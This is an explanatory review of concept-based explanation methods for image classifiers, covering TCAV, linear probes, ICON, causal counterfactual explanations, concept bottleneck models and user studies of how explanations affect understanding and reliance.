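# Concept-based explanations of AI decisions and their effect on user trust

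## Explaining a decision by concepts instead of input features

Explainable artificial intelligence tries to make the output of machine-learning models understandable to the people who build, check or use them. Many of its best-known methods produce an input-feature explanation, which scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by its influence on the output. For an image, the scores are usually shown as a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. Concept-based explanations instead explain the output by properties that people recognise and have words for, such as "striped" or "irregular border". Dermatologists already judge moles by properties like these, using the ABCDE checklist (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution). Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) compared the inner workings of a melanoma classifier with that checklist in *Mechanistic understanding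 and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*.

### Layers and activations

An image classifier gives a picture a score for each label on a fixed list, and its decision is the label with the highest score. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which receive a picture as a list of numbers. A picture of a common size, 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network transforms this list in stages called layers. In the simplest design, each unit of a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The list of results for the whole layer is that layer's activation for the picture, and the next layer takes it as input.

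Training adjusts a classifier's weights until it labels images correctly, without assigning concepts to individual units. Whatever the layers between input and output encode about the picture (their intermediate representation) is a by-product, but an orderly one. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) matched the units of two image classifiers with labels and found mostly colours and textures in the two lowest layers, while detectors for parts, objects and whole scenes were more frequent near the top. An explanation in terms of parts such as beaks therefore has to draw on a late layer.

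*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) splits the model into two parts at a chosen layer, f = g ∘ h. The first part, h, turns the picture x into the activation h(x) at that layer, and the second, g, turns the activation into the output. Concept methods analyze h(x), and to explain a decision they must also analyze how g uses it.

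### One bird, explained three ways

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph that a network labels "Northern Flicker", an American woodpecker.

The saliency map for this decision is brightest on the bird's head, around the black eye and a red stripe. One way to compute such a map is to take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Another is to cover parts of the picture and record how far the score drops.

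To explain the decision by concepts, Achtibat and colleagues traced the score back through single channels of an inner layer (a channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at every position in the picture). They looked at other pictures in which each channel mattered and named two channels "dots", one "red spot" and one "black eyes". They acknowledge that these names are their own interpretation. Each channel has its own heatmap and its own share of the score. The eyes and the red spot are on the head, as before, but the most relevant feature is the dotted texture of the plumage. This is easy to miss on the saliency map, presumably because a contribution spread over the whole torso looks faint at any one point.

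The remaining option is to describe the layer in words. For the flicker, the description might say that "units here respond to dotted surfaces, small red patches, round dark eyes and thin stripes". This example is invented, but systems that write such descriptions exist. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose a label for one unit and an image generator draw five pictures of it, then measures how strongly the unit responds and feeds the result back for the next proposal, for ten rounds. One unit first labelled "pool table" turned out to respond more to "weightlifting". Such a description covers what a layer encodes, which is more than the decision used. A network can detect the branch under a bird and ignore it when choosing the label, so explaining the flicker decision also requires a separate measurement of influence.

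A saliency map, the simplest of these explanations, shows which parts of an image mattered to a decision but not which properties of those parts. The flicker's map does not show whether the colour of the stripe mattered, or its shape, or both. Achtibat and colleagues add that maps for bird pictures almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. In their other example, a network estimated the ages of three people, and all three maps highlighted the region around the eyes. The concepts differed, with large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the person over sixty. Anyone who had only the maps would have to guess what mattered about the eye region, and might guess wrong.

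Location is still useful, and newer methods tend to keep it and attach it to concepts. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, draws a separate saliency map for each concept, so the viewer sees each concept and its location together.

### What counts as a concept

The field has no agreed definition of a concept. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, collect several from the literature: a high-level feature that people can interpret and that matters to the model's decision, any notion that natural language can describe, and a meaningful region of an image. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) lists requirements instead of a precise definition. Examples of a concept should mean the same thing to different people and resemble one another, and the concept should be necessary for predicting the class correctly.

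Kůr and colleagues define a concept as a function c: X → [0,1], where X is the set of possible inputs. A value of 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and a value in between is the degree to which it is present.

This formula is too broad. It admits "the top-left pixel is brighter than mid-grey", which would explain nothing to anyone. Kůr and colleagues do introduce concepts as properties that humans understand, but the formula does not include that restriction. Requiring a concept to matter to the decision is too narrow. If "striped" only counts as a concept once the model uses it, nobody can report that a model ignores stripes. A workable definition is that a concept is a property of the input, present to a degree between 0 and 1, that people can recognise and name and that serves as the unit of an explanation. Whether the model encodes the concept, and whether the output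 depends on it, are empirical questions.

People can recognise and name a texture like "striped", although they recognise textures more easily than they name them. In *Network Dissection*, people voted on labels for the units of a network, and the labels for textures got less support than those for objects and scenes. Examples can define a concept in place of a word. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) defined a concept by a set of pictures, in some experiments as few as 30 from a search engine, and used the label only for convenience.

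Relations between objects are harder to express as concepts than parts of objects, such as a beak. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed people photographs of trespassers near a railway, and what mattered most was how close the person stood to the tracks. One can write this as c(x) = 1 if somebody in the picture is within a metre of the rails. But if one person is standing at the rails and another is walking far off, the picture scores 1 for "close to the tracks" and 1 for "walking", and the scores don't show that they belong to different people. Lee and colleagues want concept methods to borrow relations such as IsCloseTo from formal logic, which take two objects as arguments and so record who is close to what. Relations are also harder to show to users. A beak fits into a cropped snippet, but a picture of "close to the tracks" has to include the person, the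 tracks and whatever else is in the scene, and the viewer has to work out which of these the explanation is about.

"Dangerous" usually fails as a concept. People use the word fluently, but Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, notes that even expert train drivers differ widely on whether a given traffic scene is dangerous, and on why. With that much disagreement, c(x) has no settled value, and two readers will interpret the same explanation differently. In Müller's railway experiments, "dangerous" is also the classifier's output, so using it as the explanation would be circular. To avoid confusion, Müller calls it a category and reserves "concept" for the units of the explanation. "Dangerous" may be a fair concept for another model, such as one that predicts whether a driver will brake, if that model's users agree well enough on which scenes the word covers.

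Some patterns have no human name. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol baffled top players, and the program went on to win. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suppose that a general pattern on the board lay behind the move, one that people have yet to understand. Such a pattern is a function from inputs to [0,1], but it is not yet a concept because nobody can recognise it. People can sometimes learn to recognise such patterns. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted patterns from the chess program AlphaZero that human games did not contain and taught them to four of the world's top grandmasters through example positions. All four then did better than at baseline. But grandmasters with time to study are an unusually favourable case, and a user who needs to understand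 one decision the same day gets no such lessons.

Hewitt and colleagues go further and argue that familiar words mislead even when they seem to fit. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit matches the human concept exactly, and Hewitt and colleagues would rather coin a new word as a reminder that it probably does not. They grant that a longer description in ordinary words might work, but object that it would be too cumbersome to use. Either way, an explanation in everyday concepts leaves out whatever the model computes that those concepts do not cover, and a reader cannot tell from the explanation how much is missing.

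### How the methods differ

Most networks in use came out of ordinary training, so their explanations have to be computed afterwards, or post hoc. A concept bottleneck model instead first predicts named concepts and then computes its decision from those predictions. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model's computation and may not match it. For example, according to Kůr and colleagues, many post-hoc methods rebuild the activation from the concepts they have found and then explain the prediction from the rebuilt activation, which may differ from the model's original prediction.

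The source of the concepts also matters. In Kim and colleagues' method, the analyst supplies them, for example by collecting pictures of stripes, and then measures how sensitive the "zebra" score is to a shift towards "striped" in the network's activations. If the network relies on savannah grass but the analyst doesn't test for grass, the method will miss it. Discovery methods instead search the activations for recurring patterns. They commonly use sparse autoencoders at present, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many. These can find the grass, but only as an unlabelled pattern that someone must then interpret.

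An explanation may concern one decision or a whole class of them. In the kind of concept bottleneck model that *Show and Tell* (2025) describes, each class has a fixed weight for each concept, and those weights are the rule for the class. For one picture, the contribution of a concept is its weight times the strength of the concept in that picture, relative to the training data. In an invented example, the class "Northern Flicker" has a weight of 0.8 for "red spot" and 0.5 for "dotted". In a photograph where the red spot is barely visible (0.2) and the dots are prominent (3.0), the contributions are 0.16 and 1.5. The red spot has the larger weight for the class, but the dots contributed more to this decision, so an explanation of the class can be wrong about a single photograph. Generalising from single pictures to the class is also unreliable, because explanations of two pictures in the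 same class can contradict each other, as Kim and colleagues point out.

These choices can be combined freely. Kim and colleagues' method is post hoc, uses supplied concepts, and explains decisions for a whole class. The analysis of the flicker was also post hoc, but it took its concepts from the network and explained a single decision.

### From the model to the person's decision

For an explanation to do a user any good, three links have to hold. The explanation must describe what determined the model's output; the degree to which it does so is its faithfulness. The person must then understand the model better for having read it. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *INTERPRETO*, offer a demanding test of that: someone who can predict the concept values from the input, and the output from the concept values, can simulate the model. And the person must act well on the result. Reliance,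 which means acting on the model's output, is appropriate when the person follows right outputs and rejects wrong ones. (Trust is a belief, namely that one can depend on the model, and it needs measures of its own.)

Users can miss what a faithful explanation shows. Müller and Klausing explained each verdict of a simulated railway classifier with five other photographs that were said to activate it in a similar way. Because there was no real network, the explanations were true by stipulation. When all five photographs shared the background of the original, the classifier was using the background, which was irrelevant to danger in these scenes. Participants had been warned in an instruction video that too much similarity casts doubt on how well a system will handle new images. Yet only 5 of the 59 gave clearly higher ratings when the backgrounds varied. Another 14 preferred the repeated background,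 and the rest rated the two almost the same.

Users can also understand an explanation that is wrong about the model. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) traced predicted concepts back to the pixels behind them and found that those pixels usually had little to do with the concept. In one picture, the pixels behind "dagger-shaped bill" did lie where a person would look, but the same pixels also drove the network's predictions of other concepts. A viewer who didn't know this would reasonably conclude that the network had judged the bill's shape by looking at the bill.

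People can rely on a model inappropriately even when its explanation is accurate and they understand it. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) describes a network that labelled an ox as a dalmatian, with the concept "spotted" contributing more than half of the dalmatian score. Suppose this explanation is accurate and a picture archivist correctly understands that the network relied on the spots. She may still file the ox under dogs because she is in a hurry and the last hundred labels were right. Her colleague never opens the explanation, but he sees the horns and corrects the label. He relied on the model appropriately and would get a perfect score in a study that recorded only how often people caught its errors, even though he learned nothing about the model.

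## Concepts as directions in a network's activations

A layer's activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If pictures of striped things lie in one region of that space and other pictures lie elsewhere, some direction points from the others towards the striped ones. Kim and colleagues call this direction a concept activation vector, though "concept direction" is plainer. Their method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), measures how a class score changes when the activation moves slightly in that direction.

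### The test, step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes affect a network's "zebra" score. She collects pictures of striped things, which need not come from the network's training data, and random pictures as counterexamples. She runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the activations h(x). Then she trains a linear classifier, which separates the two sets of activations as well as it can with a flat boundary. The concept direction v is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the striped side.

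The rest of the network, g, turns the activation into class scores. The gradient of the zebra score lists how fast that score rises as each number in the activation rises. Its dot product with v is the rate at which the score rises along the concept direction, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

S(x) = ∇g_zebra(h(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S is positive:

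TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

In an invented layer with two units, the striped pictures have a mean activation of (5, 6) and the random ones (2, 2). The difference, (3, 4), has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives v = (0.6, 0.8). (Subtracting the means is a simpler alternative to training a classifier; *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes both.) For one zebra picture the gradient is (0.5, −0.1), so S = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0.22. A small step towards "striped" would raise this picture's zebra score by about 0.22 times the length of the step. For another picture the gradient is (−0.4, 0.1), so S = −0.24 + 0.08 = −0.16, and the same step would lower the score. If S is positive for four of the analyst's five zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

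A score of 0.8 means little on its own, because any two sets of pictures yield a direction, even two random ones. The problem is extreme at the last layer of many classifiers, where the class score is a weighted sum of the activation. The gradient there is the same for every picture, so any direction that has an effect scores exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a fresh batch of random pictures each time. A t-test checks whether the resulting scores differ from 0.5 on average, since a meaningless direction should be as likely to raise the class score as to lower it. The concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras in one layer but failed this test. With 500 runs, however, even a slight departure from 0.5 can pass, so a concept that passes may have only a small influence.

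In two widely used image classifiers, the method found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "female" for aprons. It was more useful on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm typical of a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

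Because the score counts only signs, a picture with S = 0.22 adds as much to it as one with S = 0.001, even though the second may well turn negative when the analyst repeats the procedure with other random pictures. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said et al., 2026) shows that more examples make the direction more stable but do not solve this problem, since S is still equally likely to be positive or negative for a concept with no real influence. The paper replaces the yes-or-no count with Φ(S/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the amount by which S typically varies when v is estimated afresh. If τ is 0.11, the picture with S = 0.22 counts as 0.98, the one with S = −0.16 as 0.07, and one with S = 0.01 as 0.54. Under the paper's assumptions about the noise, each of these values is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

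This corrects for noise in v but doesn't ensure that v represents only stripes. If most of the striped examples are animals, v is partly a direction for "animal", and the improved score better estimates the combined influence of "striped" and "animal".

### What people infer from saliency maps

To test whether TCAV picks the right concept, Kim and colleagues used networks whose workings they could check. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In one network's training set the caption always named the right class, and in the others random words replaced some or all of the captions. Each network could learn to use the image, the caption or both. To find out which it used, they tested it on pictures without captions, where accuracy stays high only if the network uses the image. For cabs, all four networks relied more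 on the image than on the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the image. The TCAV scores closely matched both patterns.

They then had 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answer the same question using saliency maps. Each participant was assigned one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, they saw four pictures with their maps, rated how important the image and the caption were to the model on ten-point scales, and said how confident they were. Participants correctly identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

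That is a poor result for saliency maps, especially since the caption occupied its own area of the picture and these maps are supposed to show location. It is weaker evidence for TCAV than it looks, because nobody in the experiment saw a TCAV score, so it did not test whether the scores help people understand a model. Participants could presumably have said which of two scores was larger, but that is a much easier task than reading a heatmap.

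### From "encoded" to "used"

The classifier that yields v is an example of a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations. Researchers also use probes without the gradient step, and treat a probe's accuracy on new pictures as a measure of how well the layer encodes the concept. In Kim and colleagues' networks, probes could read colours at every layer, while accuracy for objects rose in the later ones. Probes are also increasingly common in the monitoring of language models for toxicity or deception, according to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). It is tempting to go straight from an accurate probe to a claim about the model's decision. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

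1. A linear probe can tell striped pictures from others by their activations at this layer.
2. So the layer encodes "striped".
3. The later layers respond to what this layer encodes about stripes.
4. So stripes influence the "zebra" score.

A probe's accuracy alone does not establish that a layer encodes stripes, because the probe may have memorised its examples. Language-model researchers check for this with control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they give words random labels. If a probe predicts these labels just as well, its accuracy is not evidence that the layer encodes the concept. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the CEOs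 in the example pictures wore suits.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of error in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without a certain artifact, the outline of a microscope lens, so the classifier could not have learned to rely on it. They then analyzed the classifier using test pictures in which they had pasted the artifact into some of the melanomas. The more closely the artifact was associated with melanoma in these pictures, the more importance the linear probe gave it, up to 12% of the total for all concepts and classes. Two scores based on concept directions also stayed high. These results came from the association in the test pictures and would have been false as a description of the model.

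Their alternative, ICON, analyses all the concepts and the outcome together. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among them, assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor, and reports how much remains unexplained. It attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the artifact. For a network that estimates age from brain scans, a probe ranked employment status above every other concept except age itself. ICON attributed almost none of the variance to employment status, and a separate statistical test found no sign that the estimates depended on it once age and the other concepts were taken into account. ICON still describes only what a layer encodes, and only as far as a linear method can detect it, so Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with other tests. They did this for a network meant to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans, after ICON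 indicated that it relied on sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex was no longer correlated with drinking, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Even if the layer encodes stripes, later layers may not respond to them, and probe accuracy is a bad guide to whether they do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks keep a separate activation for each patch of a picture. In the final layers, a probe could read the count accurately from the patches that contained objects, but replacing those patches' activations hardly changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, the count was hard to read from the same patches, but replacing their activations did change the answer.

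TCAV adds the gradient, which measures how the later layers respond. There is some evidence that this helps. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a probe for true and false statements in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. It ranked the features by how well they lined up with the probe and by the gradient of the model's behaviour, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

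A positive gradient along v still does not prove that stripes influence the score, because v may be the wrong direction to step in. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the direction for reading a concept from the direction in which the activation moves when the concept becomes more present. Suppose stripes add only to the first of two units, while brightness adds equally to both. Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the brightness and leaves the stripes, so a good probe has the direction (1, −1). But adding stripes moves the activation along (1, 0). If the gradient of the zebra score is (0.5, 0.8), a step along (1, 0) raises the score by 0.5, while a step along (1, −1) lowers it by 0.3. TCAV with the probe's direction would therefore give the wrong sign. Using the difference between the mean activations for striped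 and random pictures avoids the error in this case, provided the two sets are equally bright on average.

Even with the right direction, S measures how the score would change after a tiny step from the picture's current activations, not how much the stripes in the picture contributed to the score. It can be positive for a zebra in fog whose stripes are invisible, and zero for a boldly striped zebra if the score has levelled off and more stripes would not raise it. A single direction may also be too crude to represent a concept. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) treats it as a first approximation that may miss abstract or relational properties, such as a person being close to the tracks.

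### The analyst's choice of pictures and concepts

Rane and colleagues chose test pictures that would cause problems, and others have deliberately attacked TCAV itself, as in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021). Ordinary picture collections can cause problems too. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023) explained one scene classifier twice, using concept labels from two standard collections, ADE20k and Pascal. Their simplest method fits a weighted sum of concepts to the classifier's predictions. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 units they compared, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

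For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions learned for the same concept from the two collections, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average over 32 concepts was below 0.1, although the probes recognised the concepts reasonably well in their own collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the make-up of the collections. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Another possible cause is that each probe learns to cancel whatever else varies in its own collection, so its direction can differ from the change in activations that adding the concept to a picture would produce. Two probes can therefore both recognise rocks and still point in unrelated directions. The comparison did not cover TCAV scores, so it doesn't show how often an analyst would reach a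 different conclusion about a class. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures that resemble the model's training data, which is hard because few collections have concept labels.

They also questioned whether the concepts in common use can explain the classes at all. If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a bathtub, bathtubs should be easier to learn than bathrooms. To test this, they trained linear models to detect the concepts from the features of an existing network. They scored concepts and classes on a scale from 0 to 100 that corrects for how common each one is. The median score was 7.6 for the concepts and 37.5 for the scenes. For a standard set of bird pictures, it was 2.3 for the concepts and 65.9 for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3, and all five main concepts in its explanation scored lower, from toilet (39.9) down to bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

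The gap probably arises because a bathroom fills the whole picture and the classifier was trained to recognise scenes, whereas a screen door may occupy one corner and appear in few labelled pictures. Several unreliable cues can add up to a reliable one, so a network that detects toilets, bathtubs and showers badly might still detect bathrooms well. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. But a user who reads "bathtub" in an explanation would wrongly assume that the network can recognise one.

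In the last part of their study, they recruited 125 participants through Mechanical Turk and gave them either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example pictures per class. Those given concepts marked which ones were present in a new picture, and an interface added up the scores for four classes. The participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Present concepts recognised | Model's output predicted |
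|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column uses the class that scored highest given the concepts the participant had marked. The study used only pictures for which correct marking led to the model's own answer, so any shortfall from 100% came entirely from mistakes in recognising concepts. The advantage over example pictures was at most five percentage points, and results varied very widely between participants.

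Participants also chose how many concepts they would want, after seeing how much more often the longer explanations matched the model. Of these participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend no more than 32, while existing methods draw on hundreds. This limit mostly reflects preference, since predictions were about as good with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody tried the task with 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that developers looking for a fault might accept a longer list. A short list is also less likely to be complete, that is, sufficient to recover the model's outputs.

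### Changing the concept in the picture

A more direct way to find out whether grey hair makes a classifier label someone as old is to change the hair and run the classifier again. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, do this with a generator that redraws a photograph with chosen concepts altered. They add a causal model of how the concepts affect one another in the world, so that making someone older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. Their measure is the probability of sufficiency:

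PS = P(output would be "old" if the hair were made grey | hair is not grey, output is "young")

They tested it on classifiers of celebrity portraits. Among people whom the first classifier had labelled young, making the hair grey changed the label with a probability of 0.318, and adding glasses did so with a probability of 0.002. The probability for grey hair was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women, a difference that should be investigated before anyone uses such a classifier. The causal model matters most for concepts that affect other concepts. In a second classifier, which labelled faces as attractive or not, adding makeup to young women changed the label to "attractive" with a probability of 0.410. The probability was 0.353 when makeup could not also alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

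Bjøru and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for the second classifier, and the two methods gave very different results for arched eyebrows. In the TCAV test, a step towards arched eyebrows raised the attractiveness score for nearly all the faces (0.995 for women and 0.977 for men). Redrawing young people's faces with arched eyebrows changed the label to "attractive" with a probability of only 0.034 for women and 0.003 for men. The gap arises partly because the methods measure different things, since a small step can raise the score of almost every face without moving many of them over the threshold. But removing arched eyebrows changed the label to "attractive" more often than adding them did, with probabilities of 0.085 for women and 0.214 for men, so the methods also differ on whether arched eyebrows help. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the TCAV direction was influenced by concepts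 that occur with arched eyebrows in the photographs.

That is plausible given the microscope experiment, but the generator could also be responsible. It was trained on the same photographs, and Bjøru and colleagues checked only by eye that it changed nothing besides the intended concept. They concede that the poor quality of some grey-haired portraits may have affected the results. The causal model is also open to dispute, since the direction of many of its arrows came from a language model. Settling the question about eyebrows would require a classifier whose use of eyebrows is known in advance, like the networks that Kim and colleagues trained with captions.

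## Models that decide through named concepts

An analyst can find out whether an ordinary classifier uses a concept such as eyebrows only after it has been trained. A concept bottleneck model should make this search unnecessary, because its decision can depend only on the concepts it has predicted. Researchers had built such models for faces and animals years earlier, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They gave one layer of a modern network one unit per concept and trained each unit to predict its concept.

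In their notation, the first part of the model turns the picture x into concept values, c = g(x), and the second turns those values into the decision, y = f(c). (Here g is the earlier part of the network, not the later part as in the formulas above.) Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer. Koh and colleagues had two such collections. One held 36,369 knee X-rays with an arthritis grade and ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other held 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

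### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from pictures, while f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model is in use, and f then has to cope with g's mistakes for the first time. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adjust to those mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

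task loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts count. If λ is small, the network can distort its concepts to get more answers right, and at λ = 0 it is an ordinary network.

| Training | Typical error in the knee grade (0–3) | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

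The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade. It reduced accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points, and joint training recovered most of the loss. The bird models got about 3% of the concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on an ordinary network, so training a network on the concepts makes them easier to read from it.

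### Correcting a concept

Suppose a small model decides whether a woodpecker is a Northern Flicker from three concepts, "red spot", "white back" and "dotted breast". For one photograph g predicts the values 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The weights in f are 2, −1 and 1.5, with a bias of −2, so the score is

2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.7 − 2 = 0.65

The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns this into a probability of about 0.66, and the model answers "flicker". A birder looks at the photograph, sees that the back is plainly white and changes 0.2 to 1. The score falls to −0.15 and the probability to about 0.46, which reverses the decision. (The numbers are invented.)

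Such a change is called an intervention. It alters a number inside the model but not the picture, whereas Bjøru and colleagues redrew the portraits themselves. It also doesn't show what causes what in the world. Swelling doesn't cause arthritis, as Koh and colleagues point out, but if it usually accompanies arthritis, correcting a wrong value for "swelling" can still improve the predicted grade.

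To measure how much interventions help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concept values with the labels from their datasets. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. The bird task needed corrections to several groups of concepts, partly because the groups were corrected in random order. Independent training gave the best results once all the concepts were correct, because its f had learned from true values. After joint training with λ = 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

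Another problem with the bird models trained sequentially or jointly is that their f receives unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so no particular number means "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". When they passed probabilities to f instead, interventions worked better, but the error before any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

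These tests assume that the person correcting the model's concepts is always right. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, varied that assumption using pictures of fictional robots. A known rule sorts the robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by the shape or presence of their body parts. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A bottleneck model with the concepts from the rule classified 84.5% correctly, and 92.0% after perfect corrections.

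Skirzyński and colleagues then tried two fallible interveners, a simulated expert and a language model that looked at the picture, each right about 80% of the time. The expert achieved 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would give, and the language model only 11%. Most of the difference came from a single concept, whether the robot has knees. The bottleneck model could only guess at knees, so correcting that concept mattered most, but the language model could only guess too. When they swapped the two interveners' answers about knees, the gains swapped as well. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful an intervener will be.

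When Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a constraint that in effect set the weight for knees, the weak concept, to zero, the model became more accurate on its own. But correcting every concept then added only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint, so the unconstrained model was more accurate after correction.

Interventions can also save work. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to check completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block that must contain all nine digits. The models had to be right on 99% of the boards they judged and could pass the rest to a person. Without any help, the bottleneck model judged 80% of clearly legible boards, while an ordinary network judged 3%. The task is about as favourable to a bottleneck model as one could design, because the answer follows logically from the concepts, but small errors add up. If each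 concept is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards contain at least one wrong concept. If each is wrong 3% of the time, 56% do. On blurrier boards, where each concept was only a few percentage points less accurate, the bottleneck model judged 59% on its own.

### Cheaper concepts and richer ones

The original design needs a label for every concept in every training picture, which meant 112 labels for each bird photograph. Few datasets have such labels. Skirzyński and colleagues examined which datasets were used in 123 papers since 2020 and found that 72 of the papers relied on the same bird photographs.

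Post-hoc bottleneck models start from a trained network and measure how far its activation lies along each of several concept directions, like those in TCAV. They then train only a new f on these measurements. Label-free models need no concept labels from people. A language model can propose the concepts ("white back", "dotted breast"), and a model such as CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, supplies the target values for the concept units. LaBo, a related design, uses the similarity between the picture and each phrase directly as the concept value.

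Developers of software built on language models have arrived at much the same structure. They write a fixed list of questions, about whether an AI agent may take its next action, for example, and a rule that turns the language model's answers into a decision. Skirzyński and colleagues count this as a concept bottleneck model in which the questions are the concepts.

Concept embedding models are meant to recover lost accuracy by giving f more than one number per concept. For each picture, the network computes one vector for "white back present" and another for "white back absent", and mixes them in proportion to the predicted probability. An intervention selects one of the two vectors. Kůr and colleagues note that because both vectors are computed from the picture, they can contain information that the probability does not.

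De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, combined such vectors with concepts the model learns on its own. On seven image datasets, their model was more accurate than the other concept-based models they tested and nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. On a task with 200 classes and only 30 concepts, it improved on the next best by up to 17%. One drawback is that the model computes new weights for every image, so users can see why it labeled a particular image as it did but can't get a fixed rule for the class.

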